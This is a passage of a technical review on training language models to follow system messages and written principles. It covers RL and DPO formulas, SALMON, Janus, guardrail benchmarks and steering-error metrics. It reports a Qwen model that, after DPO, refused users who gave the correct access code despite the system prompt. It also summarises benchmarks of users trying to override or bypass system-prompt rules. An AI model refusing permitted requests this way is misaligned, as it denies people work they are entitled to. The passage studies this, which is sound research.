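$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So training pushes the policy towards $\pi^*$, where each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score.

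Next, let a principle $p$ (or a list of them) be drawn at random for each prompt and given only to the reward model. The policy has to use one distribution over answers whatever the draw, so all that counts is each answer's average score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\mathbb{E}_p[r(x,y,p)]/\beta\big).$$

A policy shown the principle faces a separate problem for each $p$, with its own solution:

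$$\pi^*(y \mid x, p) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x, p)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y,p)/\beta\big).$$

The principle survives in the second formula, while the first has averaged it away.

This hypothetical example uses two opposed principles, "be brief" and "be thorough", each drawn half the time. The policy chooses between a sentence, a paragraph and a full page. The starting model gives each length a probability of one third, with or without the principle in its prompt, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The scores below are invented, and the last three columns are calculated from the formulas.

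| Answer | Score for "be brief" | Score for "be thorough" | Not shown the principle | Shown "be brief" | Shown "be thorough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1.0 | 0.0 | 28.6% | 82.0% | 1.5% |
| Paragraph | 0.6 | 0.6 | 42.7% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Full page | 0.0 | 1.0 | 28.6% | 1.5% | 82.0% |

The policy not shown the principle shifts towards answering with a paragraph, a compromise that neither judge scores very low. When the judge rewards brevity, this policy's expected score is 0.54, barely up from 0.53 before training, while the policy shown the principle reaches 0.92.

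A user could still type "be brief" to the first policy, which may have learned to follow such requests before reinforcement learning. Suppose that with those words in the prompt, the starting model gives the sentence a probability of 60%, the paragraph 30% and the page 10%. If the training has the same effect on this prompt as on the others, these become 52%, 39% and 9%. The policy still responds to the request, but less than it did before training.

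Most of SALMON's principles rarely conflict, so averaging does little harm. An answer can be honest, creative and fluent at once. But the reward model's ten principles included "Concise", while the 14 used for reinforcement learning omitted it and kept "Comprehensive". Together with the length bonus, this tilted Dromedary-2's default towards long answers, even for later users who might want short ones.

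Showing the model the principle also has limits. The second formula multiplies by the starting probability, so an answer the model would almost never write remains rare. Suppose that, even when asked to be brief, the starting model writes the single sentence once in 10,000 tries and otherwise writes the paragraph and the page equally often. Training then raises the sentence's frequency only to about 9 in 10,000, despite its perfect score. In practice, the model might never write the sentence during training, and so never be rewarded for it.

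### Control for developers and control for users

SALMON falls under the first formula because only its reward model reads the principles. Its training therefore gives control to developers but not, by itself, to users.

Sun and colleagues wrote separate sets of principles for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, then trained a separate copy of the Llama 2 base model on each set for 20 to 50 steps of reinforcement learning. They then gave the resulting models a multiple-choice test.

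| Test category | Base model | Helpful principles | Harmless principles | Honest principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Harmless | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Honest | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Each set of principles raised the score in its own category by two or three points, and the harmless set lowered helpfulness by four points. So the written principles steer the training, though only slightly in such short runs. Switching from one behaviour to another requires loading a different model.

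The reward model can also give users some control without training the policy. Sun and colleagues drew 64 answers from one policy and used the reward model to choose the best one under each set of principles. This method, called best-of-N sampling, can only choose among answers the policy already writes. When the prompt asked for a hacking forum on the dark web, the answer chosen under the helpful principles declined but named legal places to learn about security. The harmless principles led to a brief refusal, and the honest ones to an explanation that the AI cannot access the dark web. For a prompt about a medieval knight introducing himself at a banquet, the three chosen answers were much alike.

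*RewardAnything* criticizes SALMON for never systematically testing how well its reward model handles new principles, and notes that other researchers had no access to the reward model or its synthetic training data. It then trains its own policy using a newer reward model and a single written principle. The principle asks the policy to refuse harmful requests, to stop refusing safe ones, and to make its refusals gentle and offer an alternative. It also ranks these goals in case they conflict. This principle was not among the 200 used to train and test the reward model.

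The policy was Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, trained on 2,000 safety prompts with no example answers or preference labels. For comparison, the same model was trained on the same prompts against Skywork, a strong reward model with a fixed standard. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound dangerous, the policy trained on the principle refused slightly fewer safe requests than the original model or the Skywork version. It still refused most unsafe requests, but more of its refusals were warm and offered an alternative. GPT-4.1 also preferred its answers on MT-Bench.

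This is good evidence that one paragraph of text can replace a preference dataset. *RewardAnything* also says that the method lets users steer models flexibly, but here that requires the hardware to run reinforcement learning. Because training used only one principle, the policy could not end up averaging across several, and showing it the principle would have made little difference to the result. Training also did not reward the policy for responding to a different principle. The paper describes no comparison with Qwen3-8B given the paragraph as a system message without this training, so it is unknown how much the training adds to a good prompt.

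The reward model's performance depends heavily on how well the principle is written. In *RewardAnything*'s tests, the model could do worse with a principle that listed two goals without ranking them than with one that read only "Good responses are preferred." Instructions for resolving conflicts between goals helped the most.

### Rubrics, and principles that follow from the request

Most recent work of this kind uses rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the reward as

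$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $s$ scores the answer on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. Unlike SALMON's labelling rule, this lets a developer say how much each criterion counts.

The policy often doesn't see the rubric. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy answers the task prompt, and a judge model then checks the answers against a rubric written for that prompt. Hiding the rubric does much less harm here than in the example of brief and thorough answers. If each request has its own fixed rubric, the average over principles has only one term, and the policy can learn to infer from the request what a good answer needs. But because it learns only one standard for each request, it doesn't learn to answer the same request differently for different readers, which steering requires.

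### Policies that receive what the scorer receives

*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) is a precursor to reinforcement learning on principle-conditioned rewards. It trained one model to trade off several rewards and let the user set the balance after training. On two summarisation datasets, it gave better trade-offs than earlier methods and did not need a separate model for each balance. However, the user sets numerical weights instead of writing a principle.

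Researchers have since disagreed about where to supply those weights, and the choice matters a good deal. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) separates methods that describe the preference in the prompt from those that build it into the model's parameters.

*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) comes closest to testing the two formulas directly. Its method, LambdaMix, attaches two adapters (small sets of extra weights) to a frozen language model. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much helpfulness counts relative to harmlessness. During training, this setting controls both how the adapters are mixed to generate the answer and how the two rewards are weighted to score it. The setting therefore acts as a principle given to both the policy and the scorer.

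Karouzos and Aletras then removed parts of this design. They tried eleven settings on each version of Qwen3.5-9B and measured the gap between the highest and lowest average scores. A wide gap means the setting changes the answers.

| Training | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Setting controls both the adapters and the rewards | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Setting controls the rewards only | 0.14 | 0.17 |
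| Setting controls the adapters only | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Setting fixed at an even balance | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Setting controls the rewards and appears in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The second row is the nearest equivalent to SALMON, because the scorer's standard varies but the policy never sees it. The trained policy is almost as unresponsive as one trained on a single even balance, as the averaging formula predicts. The same pattern held when the two goals were solving mathematics problems and following format instructions. The range in accuracy was 0.29 for the full method and 0.02 when only the rewards varied.

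The last row is less encouraging for steering through prompts. Putting the setting in the prompt gave roughly twice the range of the fixed policy, but far less than the adapters. Karouzos and Aletras suggest that a model with the setting in its prompt must first learn how the text should change its response. Written principles may well do better, because "be brief" already means something to a pretrained model, while a numerical weight on harmlessness probably means very little. The experiment cannot settle that, and with only two goals it provides no evidence about unseen values.

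A robotics study also supports showing the policy its goal. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on many variations of a reward and told the agent which variation applied to each update. Removing that information lowered performance across 18 tasks, even though the data and rewards stayed the same. Three ways of supplying it worked about equally well, which seems to conflict with the gap between prompts and adapters in LambdaMix. But this comparison measured how well the robots did their main task, not how far a user could steer them.

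In the language-model experiments by Chang and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues, the policy's prompt includes the goal as text, and formulas and programs do the scoring. A small run in *Autorubric* (2026) comes closer to open-ended values because a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scores the answers. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the run used 402 demanding instruction-following prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria written by experts. Most of the criteria presumably check things the prompt asks for, in which case the policy's prompt contains roughly what the judge will check.

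On 81 prompts kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The answers also became a third shorter, so the higher scores did not come from padding. These results probably overstate the gain somewhat, because the best of ten checkpoints was chosen using the same 81 prompts, and the average score on the training prompts began to fall after the third pass through the data. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so the run shows what a reward can add to a policy that follows written instructions fairly well, but not whether a reward could teach that skill from the start.

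## The case for combining demonstrations with a preference signal

Demonstrations show a model responses that follow a system message, but none that fail to. Suppose a message asks for fewer than 100 words and the demonstration has 90. That example is consistent with several lessons, such as being brief, covering only the main point or skipping the introduction. If training also includes a 160-word answer to the same request, marked as worse, length becomes a much more likely explanation for why the 90-word answer is better.

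People who favour combining the methods start with SFT and then add comparisons that depend on the system message. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives two reasons for following SFT with DPO. First, an open-ended writing task rarely has a single best answer, so comparisons can teach the model relative quality instead of having it imitate one target. Second, when instructions include constraints, a rejected answer shows the model where the constraint lies. The report cites length control as a success.

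### Two good answers, only one of which fits

Lee and colleagues paired each preferred answer with an answer to the same request written for a different system message. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both, so they differ little in general quality and mainly in how well they fit the stated values.

With this pairing, if a request appears with only one of its system messages, a model can learn to favour the answer preferred under that message whatever the system message says. Gallego (2025), in *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, prevents this by using the same two answers twice. In one task, writing a film review, the absurd review is preferred to the conventional one when the system prompt asks for fragmented and illogical text. The preference is reversed when the prompt asks for clear, conventional prose. As with SALMON's labels, a model that ignores the prompt cannot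 get both comparisons right.

Gallego trained five models on 900 samples of this kind, built from four writing rubrics with three target levels each. A judge model then scored new answers from 0 to 100, and an answer succeeded if its score fell in the band the system prompt called for. Mistral-Nemo-12B's success rate rose from 60% to 83%, and the other four gained 9 to 26 percentage points. The test reused the training rubrics, and Gallego did not train a comparison model on the preferred answers alone. So the pairing works, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it works better than demonstrations alone.

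In an earlier experiment, Gallego (2024), in *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, trained two versions of the SOLAR model, with and without the reversal. Both learned from pairs of safe and uncensored answers under a system prompt asking for safety. One was also trained on the reversed pairs, under a prompt asking for an uncensored assistant.

| SOLAR-Instruct-10.7B | Follows the safe prompt | Follows the uncensored prompt |
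|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88% | 65% |
| DPO with the safe prompt only | 100% | 0% |
| DPO with both prompts | 100% | 96% |

DPO with a single prompt destroyed a steering ability the model already had. The single prompt is comparable to the frozen prompts in the Sokoban experiment. Preference training helps steering only if the preferences change with the system message.

### The loss with the system message in the condition

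DPO follows from the formula for a policy shown the principle. Putting the system message $s$ in place of the principle, taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid s,x)}{\pi_0(y \mid s,x)} + \beta \log Z(s,x).$$

The last term, which comes from making the probabilities add up to 1, is the same for every answer to a given message and request, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the usual reward-model loss, with the policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$, produces

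$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid s,x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid s,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid s,x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid s,x)}\right)\right],$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. In effect, the policy serves as its own principle-conditioned reward model. In theory this loss leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning on the same reward, but only if the pairs cover the answers that the policy might give.

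The formula also shows why reversed pairs are useful. Let $d$ be the expression inside $\sigma$ for one ordering of two answers. If a policy ignores $s$, switching to the system message that reverses the preference only flips the sign of $d$. The policy's total loss on the two comparisons is then $-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$, which is never below $2\log 2$. The loss already equals $2\log 2$ before training, when $d$ is zero, so the policy can reduce it only by responding to the system message.

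The DPO loss has a weakness: it depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. Suppose training makes the preferred answer half as likely and the rejected answer one-twentieth as likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.58, even though the preferred answer has become less likely. SFT directly raises the preferred answer's probability, which is one argument for keeping the demonstrations. ORPO combines demonstrations and preferences in one training stage by adding a term to the SFT loss that compares the two answers.

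It is also possible to compare the same answer under different messages. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, did this without demonstrations or preference labels. Their model writes an answer $y_1$ under a short list of principles $c_1$, and training compares its probability there with its probability under another list $c_2$. One term of the objective is

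$$\log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x,c_1)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\pi(y_1 \mid x,c_1) + \pi(y_1 \mid x,c_2)\big]}.$$

This term is zero if the list of principles makes no difference to the answer's probability, and it approaches $\log 2$ if the answer would almost never occur under the other list. Raising it strengthens the statistical link between principles and answers. A second term compares different answers under the same list, much as DPO does.

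Fränken and colleagues trained the pretrained Llama 3 70B on 15 principles for summaries and held out five others. On the held-out principles, the trained model won 63% of comparisons with the untrained one, or 67% when both could reason first. The rates on the training principles were 60% and 68%, so the skill carried over almost fully to new principles. However, summarising is a narrow task, and a pretrained model is a weak baseline. They also report that the model must start with at least a weak link between principles and behaviour, and that training for too long can produce gibberish. Demonstrations are a natural way to give a model that link if it lacks one.

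For steering, the system message also has to be present when people use the model. *RubricOpt* (2026) places a written rubric before both answers during DPO, gradually removes it, and then tests the model without it. Compared with ordinary DPO, some results improved and others got worse. These results concern the model's default behaviour, so they aren't evidence for or against conditioning on a message that the user can change.

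### What the preference stage added to Janus

Lee and colleagues ran DPO on a version of Janus trained on only a third of the demonstrations, because they reserved the rest of the collection for the preference stage. They also trained a reward model on the mismatched pairs and used it to pick the best of 64 answers. The table gives average scores from 1 to 5 on the Janus test.

| Training | One answer | Best of 64 |
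|---|---|---|
| SFT on a third of the data | 4.14 | 4.28 |
| SFT on all the data (Janus 7B) | 4.17 | not reported |
| ORPO on all the data | 4.18 | not reported |
| SFT on a third of the data, then DPO | 4.24 | 4.31 |

The fairest comparison is between Janus 7B, which scored 4.17, and the DPO model, which scored 4.24, since both used data from the same collection. Janus 7B imitated all three answers to each request, while the DPO model imitated one and used the rest for contrast. The DPO model scored higher on all five parts of the test, but its gain of 0.07 is less than 2% of the range of the 1-to-5 scale. ORPO's gain of 0.01 is too small to count as evidence, and it scored lower than Janus 7B on three of the five parts.

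The gains look larger when the teacher's score is taken as a realistic upper limit. The teacher, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 4.35, which was 0.21 above the model that DPO started from, and DPO closed nearly half of that gap. But Lee and colleagues report only one training run for each method, and another run could easily shift an average by a few hundredths.

Best-of-64 sampling added 0.14 before DPO and 0.07 after it. The smaller gain after DPO makes sense because the reward model and the policy learned from the same kind of pairs. DPO trains part of the selection into the model's weights, so a user gets some of the benefit without generating 64 answers. Lee and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning against this reward model, but they give no scores for the resulting policies. The reward model needed general helpfulness data to stop it from rewarding paraphrases of the system message.

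### Larger gains on rules with clear answers

Mu and colleagues give the most complete comparison, because they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with SFT alone, DPO alone and both. The SFT stage used their mixture of real system prompts, Multifaceted Collection examples and other data. The DPO mixture contains about 30,000 pairs from three sources:

- In 9,968 pairs with real system prompts, GPT-4o's answer is preferred to the worst of three from the weaker Mistral model.
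- Another 10,000 pairs came from the Multifaceted Collection, with the mismatched answers that Janus used.
- In the remaining 10,000, the rejected answer responds to a version of the request with looser constraints.

The table shows the percentage of test items passed. The averages are calculated from the five scores.

| Test | No further training | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
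| RealGuardrails, handwritten: requests that fit or conflict with a real system prompt | 47.3 | 50.6 | 72.0 | 66.9 |
| RealGuardrails, distractors: unrelated tasks fill the conversation | 61.9 | 29.2 | 83.3 | 81.0 |
| S-RuLES: users try to get around rules for games and security tasks | 54.9 | 78.7 | 58.0 | 83.2 |
| TensorTrust: users try to steal or bypass an access code | 55.5 | 77.1 | 46.9 | 78.5 |
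| S-IFEval: precise constraints, such as a minimum number of placeholders | 66.2 | 64.3 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| Average | 57.2 | 60.0 | 67.4 | 78.7 |

On S-RuLES, most of the improvement comes from SFT. On the two RealGuardrails tests, DPO alone scores highest, though its lead over the combination of SFT and DPO is within the margin of error. On each of the five tests, the combination is either the best or statistically tied with the best, which is not true of either method alone. SFT lowered the score on the distractor test, and DPO then restored it.

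These results don't prove that imitation and comparison teach different skills, because the training data also differed. The SFT mixture included 12,541 examples in which users try to override the system prompt, plus 20,000 about harmful and harmless requests. The DPO mixture had no comparable set of attacks, so the content of the SFT examples may explain why SFT did better on S-RuLES and TensorTrust. The combined model also trained on more data than either of the others.

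The pattern held for other models. Mu and colleagues added DPO after SFT on four pretrained models, and scores on both RealGuardrails tests and S-IFEval rose for every model, by 15 to 43 points. On S-RuLES and TensorTrust, four of the eight scores fell.

One of those falls shows a risk of learning from bad examples. In some TensorTrust cases, the user gives the correct access code and the model should grant access. A Qwen 2.5 7B model did so 84.5% of the time after SFT but only 49.0% after DPO. Its resistance to hijacking rose from 35.8% to 75.8% during DPO. The model had apparently learned to refuse more often, even when the system prompt told it to comply.

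The choice of algorithm matters too. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the policy with its starting model. With the same pairs, it raised Llama 3 8B's score on the handwritten test from 46.0% to 48.5%, while DPO reached 64.9%.

DPO may have helped so much here and so little with Janus because guardrails have clear right and wrong answers, while Janus's values are less clear-cut. The guardrail rules were clear enough that the judge model agreed with the researchers' own verdicts on 94% of a sample of 134 responses. But the two projects also used different models, scores and rejected answers, which could also explain the difference.

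### Safety rules that were not in the training data

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) includes a direct comparison on unseen instructions. The system prompt contains a "safety config", a plain-language description of what the model may and may not write. One config, for a game developer, allows scenes with blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs. The same helpful answer can therefore comply with one config and violate another.

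To build training data, Zhang and colleagues sorted risky content into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations, and wrote ten templates for configs that allow some categories and forbid the rest. They collected answers from GPT-4o and from a copy with its safety training removed. They gave each answer a small penalty for every allowed risk it contained, a medium one for not addressing the request, and a large one for every forbidden risk. In each pair, the preferred answer contained no forbidden risks and had a lower total penalty than the rejected one. A refusal is therefore preferred to an answer with forbidden content, but not to a helpful answer that the config permits.

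The result was 122,000 pairs of answers. SFT used the preferred answer in each pair, and DPO then used both the preferred and rejected answers. Training excluded three risk categories (weapons, drugs and sexual content) so that configs allowing them would be new to the model.

The main score is the answer's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, made negative if the answer violates the config. Refusals score zero. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

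| Training | Score, seen configs | Score, unseen configs | Helpful and compliant, unseen | Helpful but in violation, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (config in the prompt) | 0.182 | 0.091 | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| SFT | 0.238 | 0.189 | 40.4% | 15.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.408 | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |

The strongest support for combining the methods comes from the results on unseen configs. SFT almost tripled the share of answers that were helpful and compliant, but violations rose more than fivefold. The model had learned to help with risky requests without learning the limits well enough. DPO then halved the violations and slightly increased the share of helpful, compliant answers.

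SFT had the same effect on a stronger model. After SFT alone, GPT-4o scored 0.288 on unseen configs, and the share of its answers with violations rose from 1.8% to 16.5%. Zhang and colleagues could not add DPO because OpenAI offered only SFT for that model at the time. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model with both SFT and DPO scored 0.293, so the preference stage made up for its much lower general ability.

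The unseen configs covered new topics but came from the same kind of templates as the seen ones. DPO's advantage over SFT was also smaller on unseen configs, at 0.10 compared with 0.17 on seen ones. No model received more SFT in place of DPO, so some of the gain may come from further training.

A human evaluation used five more realistic configs written with professional safety testers. The model trained with both SFT and DPO gave helpful, compliant answers to 77% of the 200 prompts and violated the config on 8%. The evaluation didn't include the model trained only with SFT, so it doesn't show how much DPO contributed.

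### Pairs that contain other models' mistakes

The argument for a preference signal is that it shows the policy how answers fail, but in these experiments the failures are mostly those of other models. Janus's rejected answers are good answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for a different reader. A small model asked to explain string lengths to a beginner is more likely to adopt a friendly tone but still open with code. Training on pairs in which each answer fully suits its own reader may never penalise this partial adaptation.

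The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes a partial remedy. For writing tasks, its developers sampled model answers, scored them with a reward model and turned them into pairs. For safety, they compared human-written refusals with refusals the SFT model produced under a special system prompt, and chose the model's. Mu and colleagues likewise expect that training on the policy's own answers, or full reinforcement learning, would make models follow system prompts more reliably, but they tested neither.

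## How much of a measured gain is steering

Much of the evidence for training on varied system messages consists of scores that one language model gave to another's answers. A higher score reflects steering only if it rose because the answer follows the stated value more closely, but a score can also rise because the answer is better for anybody. For example, a clear explanation of string lengths with a short function at the end would suit a beginner, and most experienced programmers wouldn't mind it either.

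### What Janus gained without seeing the values

Lee and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient at a time, which helps separate steering from other sources of the gain. They trained four versions of Mistral 7B on the same requests. Two versions imitated generally helpful answers, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote under stock system messages such as "You are a helpful assistant." The other two imitated the value-specific answers in the Multifaceted Collection. Within each pair, one version was trained with the system message and the other with only the request. The researchers then evaluated all four on the Janus test, where every prompt includes a new system message.

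| System message in training | Answers imitated | Janus test (1 to 5) | MT-Bench (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| Stock message | Generally helpful | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| None | Value-specific | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Value-specific | Value-specific | 4.17 | 7.74 |

The full recipe scored 0.29 points higher than the plainest one on the Janus test. Training on value-specific answers without their system messages accounted for 0.13 points of that gain, or 45%. The model in the third row was trained on three different answers to each request, with nothing to indicate why they differed. It could only learn what the answers had in common, perhaps more detail and more attention to the reader.

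The other 0.16 is the best available estimate of what the messages added. It may partly reflect better general quality, because the messages also raised the MT-Bench score from 7.61 to 7.74, and MT-Bench includes no values to follow. The estimate is also rough. GPT-4-0613 scores 4.27 in the ablation table but 4.10 in the main results, and that unexplained difference is about as large as the effect of the messages.

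Lee and colleagues also gave Janus the test requests without any system message, and its score fell only slightly. GPT-4 Turbo's score also fell slightly and remained the highest, while Mistral 7B Instruct and the pretrained Mistral model lost much more. The rubrics measure how well an answer suits the values stated in the system message, which Janus had not been given. If Janus can nearly match its usual score without them, most of that score comes from something other than following the message. The researchers present the result as a strength, since Janus still writes good answers without a message.

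One likely reason is that many of the test's values are easy to satisfy by accident. GPT-4 Turbo wrote them to suit each request. One in four concerns harmlessness, which an ordinary answer about curtains or string lengths rarely violates. Values that go against the usual answer, such as "use no code" for a programming question, would be a harder test.

The existing test could also measure steering more directly, because each request comes with three system messages. Let $S(s, s')$ be the score of an answer written under message $s$ when the judge uses the rubrics for message $s'$. The difference

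$$\mathbb{E}[S(s,s)] - \mathbb{E}[S(s,s')], \qquad s' \neq s,$$

would show how much better an answer fits its own message than somebody else's. General quality would raise both terms and largely cancel out.

As further evidence of steering, Lee and colleagues measured how much each model's answers to the same request overlapped under different system messages. They used ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how far two texts share the same words in the same order. The average overlap was 0.23 for Janus, 0.26 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.28 for GPT-4 Turbo, so Janus's answers varied most. But more variety doesn't necessarily mean better compliance, since GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied least and scored highest. The comparison also has no baseline for how much random sampling changes a model's wording when the message stays the same.

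### The teacher wrote and graded the test

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training data and the test for Janus, and it graded the results. A model that had learned to write like GPT-4 Turbo might score well for that reason alone.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of bias in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small pretrained model on each set of answers. Each teacher then judged the students against one another. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers. For example, if each student won 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score would be 20%.

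With Mistral 7B students, the average score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias doesn't always appear. Smaller students tended to show more bias, which Li and colleagues attribute to these models learning repeated surface features such as format. Janus is also a small Mistral model whose teacher graded its answers, so its narrow lead of 0.07 over Llama 3 8B Instruct is hard to trust. The ablation is easier to trust because all four versions were trained on answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

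The claim that the test values are unseen is also weak. Lee and colleagues kept training requests out of the test and reported little word overlap between training and test messages, with an average ROUGE-L of 0.17. But ROUGE-L misses paraphrases such as "assume no background knowledge" and "write for a complete beginner", which share no words. The training data contains nearly 800,000 value descriptions, so many test values probably closely resemble one of them.

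Annotators found that 23.7% of the reference answers did not comply with the system message, and they found fault with 22.8% of the rubrics. Yet Lee and colleagues removed only 24 of the 945 items. Even if all 24 had non-compliant reference answers, about 200 such answers remained among the final 921 items. The judge's instructions present each reference answer as an example of a perfect 5, including the non-compliant ones, which make up at least a fifth of the test.

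The test still has some value. The judge had instructions to apply the rubrics strictly, and the reported scores are averages over three rounds of grading. Every model was also tested on the same flawed items. Bad references probably add noise and favour GPT-4 Turbo's style, but they don't obviously favour the fourth row of the ablation over the third.

The human comparison is better evidence, because people also preferred Janus to its rivals and don't share GPT-4 Turbo's bias towards models trained on its outputs. However, the evaluators saw GPT-4 Turbo's rubrics and reference answers, and only one person judged each comparison. The evaluators were Korean undergraduates who each had two hours for 105 comparisons, or just over a minute to read the request, the system message, the supporting material and two answers. Janus's answers were also longer on average than those of Mistral 7B Instruct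 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and hurried readers may mistake length for quality. Most importantly, the evaluators did not compare the four ablated versions, so their choices don't show how much of their preference for Janus came from how well it followed the system message.

Later work scores quality and compliance separately. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) prompts a judge to assume the answer followed its instruction and to grade only its quality. The judge still uses the instruction to set expectations, so it shouldn't penalise a 50-word answer for lacking depth if the user asked for 50 words. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measures a steering method's intended effect separately from unintended changes in language quality, general abilities and safety. Neither approach checks whether asking for one change in a text also changes something else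 about it.

### Measuring the distance from the goal

Chang and colleagues check exactly that in their rewriting task, and they use formulas instead of a judge. Each quality of the text becomes a number. For reading difficulty they use the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the American school grade needed to read a text:

$$0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59.$$

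The formality score rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. The full test also measures length and variety of vocabulary. Each quality is rescaled so that 0 and 1 mark roughly the lowest and highest values in a collection of 8,303 texts.

A text is then a point in a space with one dimension for each quality. Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the text the user wants and $\hat z$ the text the model writes. The steering error is the distance between the last two:

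$$\text{steering error} = \|z^* - \hat z\|.$$

This error has two parts. Let $u$ be the direction of the requested change, a vector of length 1 pointing from $z_0$ to $z^*$. Miscalibration measures how far the model overshot or undershot in that direction, as a share of the requested change. Side effects, which Chang and colleagues call orthogonality, measure how far it strayed in other directions, as a share of the change it actually made. With $e = z^* - \hat z$,

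$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|e \cdot u|}{\|z^* - z_0\|}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\|e - (e \cdot u)\,u\|}{\|\hat z - z_0\|}.$$

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.2. The user wants to raise the difficulty to 0.7 and keep the formality the same, so $z_0 = (0.3, 0.2)$ and $z^* = (0.7, 0.2)$. The table shows three possible rewrites.

| Rewrite | Position | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
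|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder to read, formality unchanged | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Harder to read and much more formal | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Exact copy of the original | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 (nothing moved) |

The first two rewrites each make three quarters of the requested change, so a judge asked only about difficulty would rate them equally. Their side-effect scores differ. The side-effect score isn't enough by itself, though, because a model can avoid all side effects by doing nothing, as in the copy.

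Without further training, the models in this test steered poorly. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452 across the four qualities, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Its median side-effect score was 0.718, the best of any model tested with a single attempt, including GPT-4.1. It did worse when a request went against a common association, such as making a text harder to read but less formal. Instructions to change nothing else helped little.

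### What reinforcement learning changed

Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning to reduce the steering error. The training requests covered only reading difficulty and formality, and each request specified only one of the two. The table shows average results for 1,024 requests on texts not used in training.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
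|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the steering error by 60%. The original model's miscalibration was 0.986, almost what a model would score by returning every text unchanged, so most of the improvement came from making the requested change at all. The original model copied the text outright for 13.2% of requests, and the trained model never did.

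Side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. Chang and colleagues report a fall to 0.121 in their text, but their table lists that figure for the untrained model with best-of-128 sampling. A copy has no side effects, so copies lower the untrained model's average. If they all scored zero, the untrained model averaged about 0.169 on the requests where it changed something. Training therefore probably had little effect on side effects, even though the trained model made much larger changes.

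In the row for miscalibration alone, the reward measured only how well the model made the requested change, and side effects more than doubled. A principle-conditioned reward that scores only formality when the principle is "be more formal" would also fail to penalize side effects. To discourage them, the principle or the scorer must also cover what should stay the same. That's easy with two formulas, but an open-ended answer has countless qualities that a user might want left alone.

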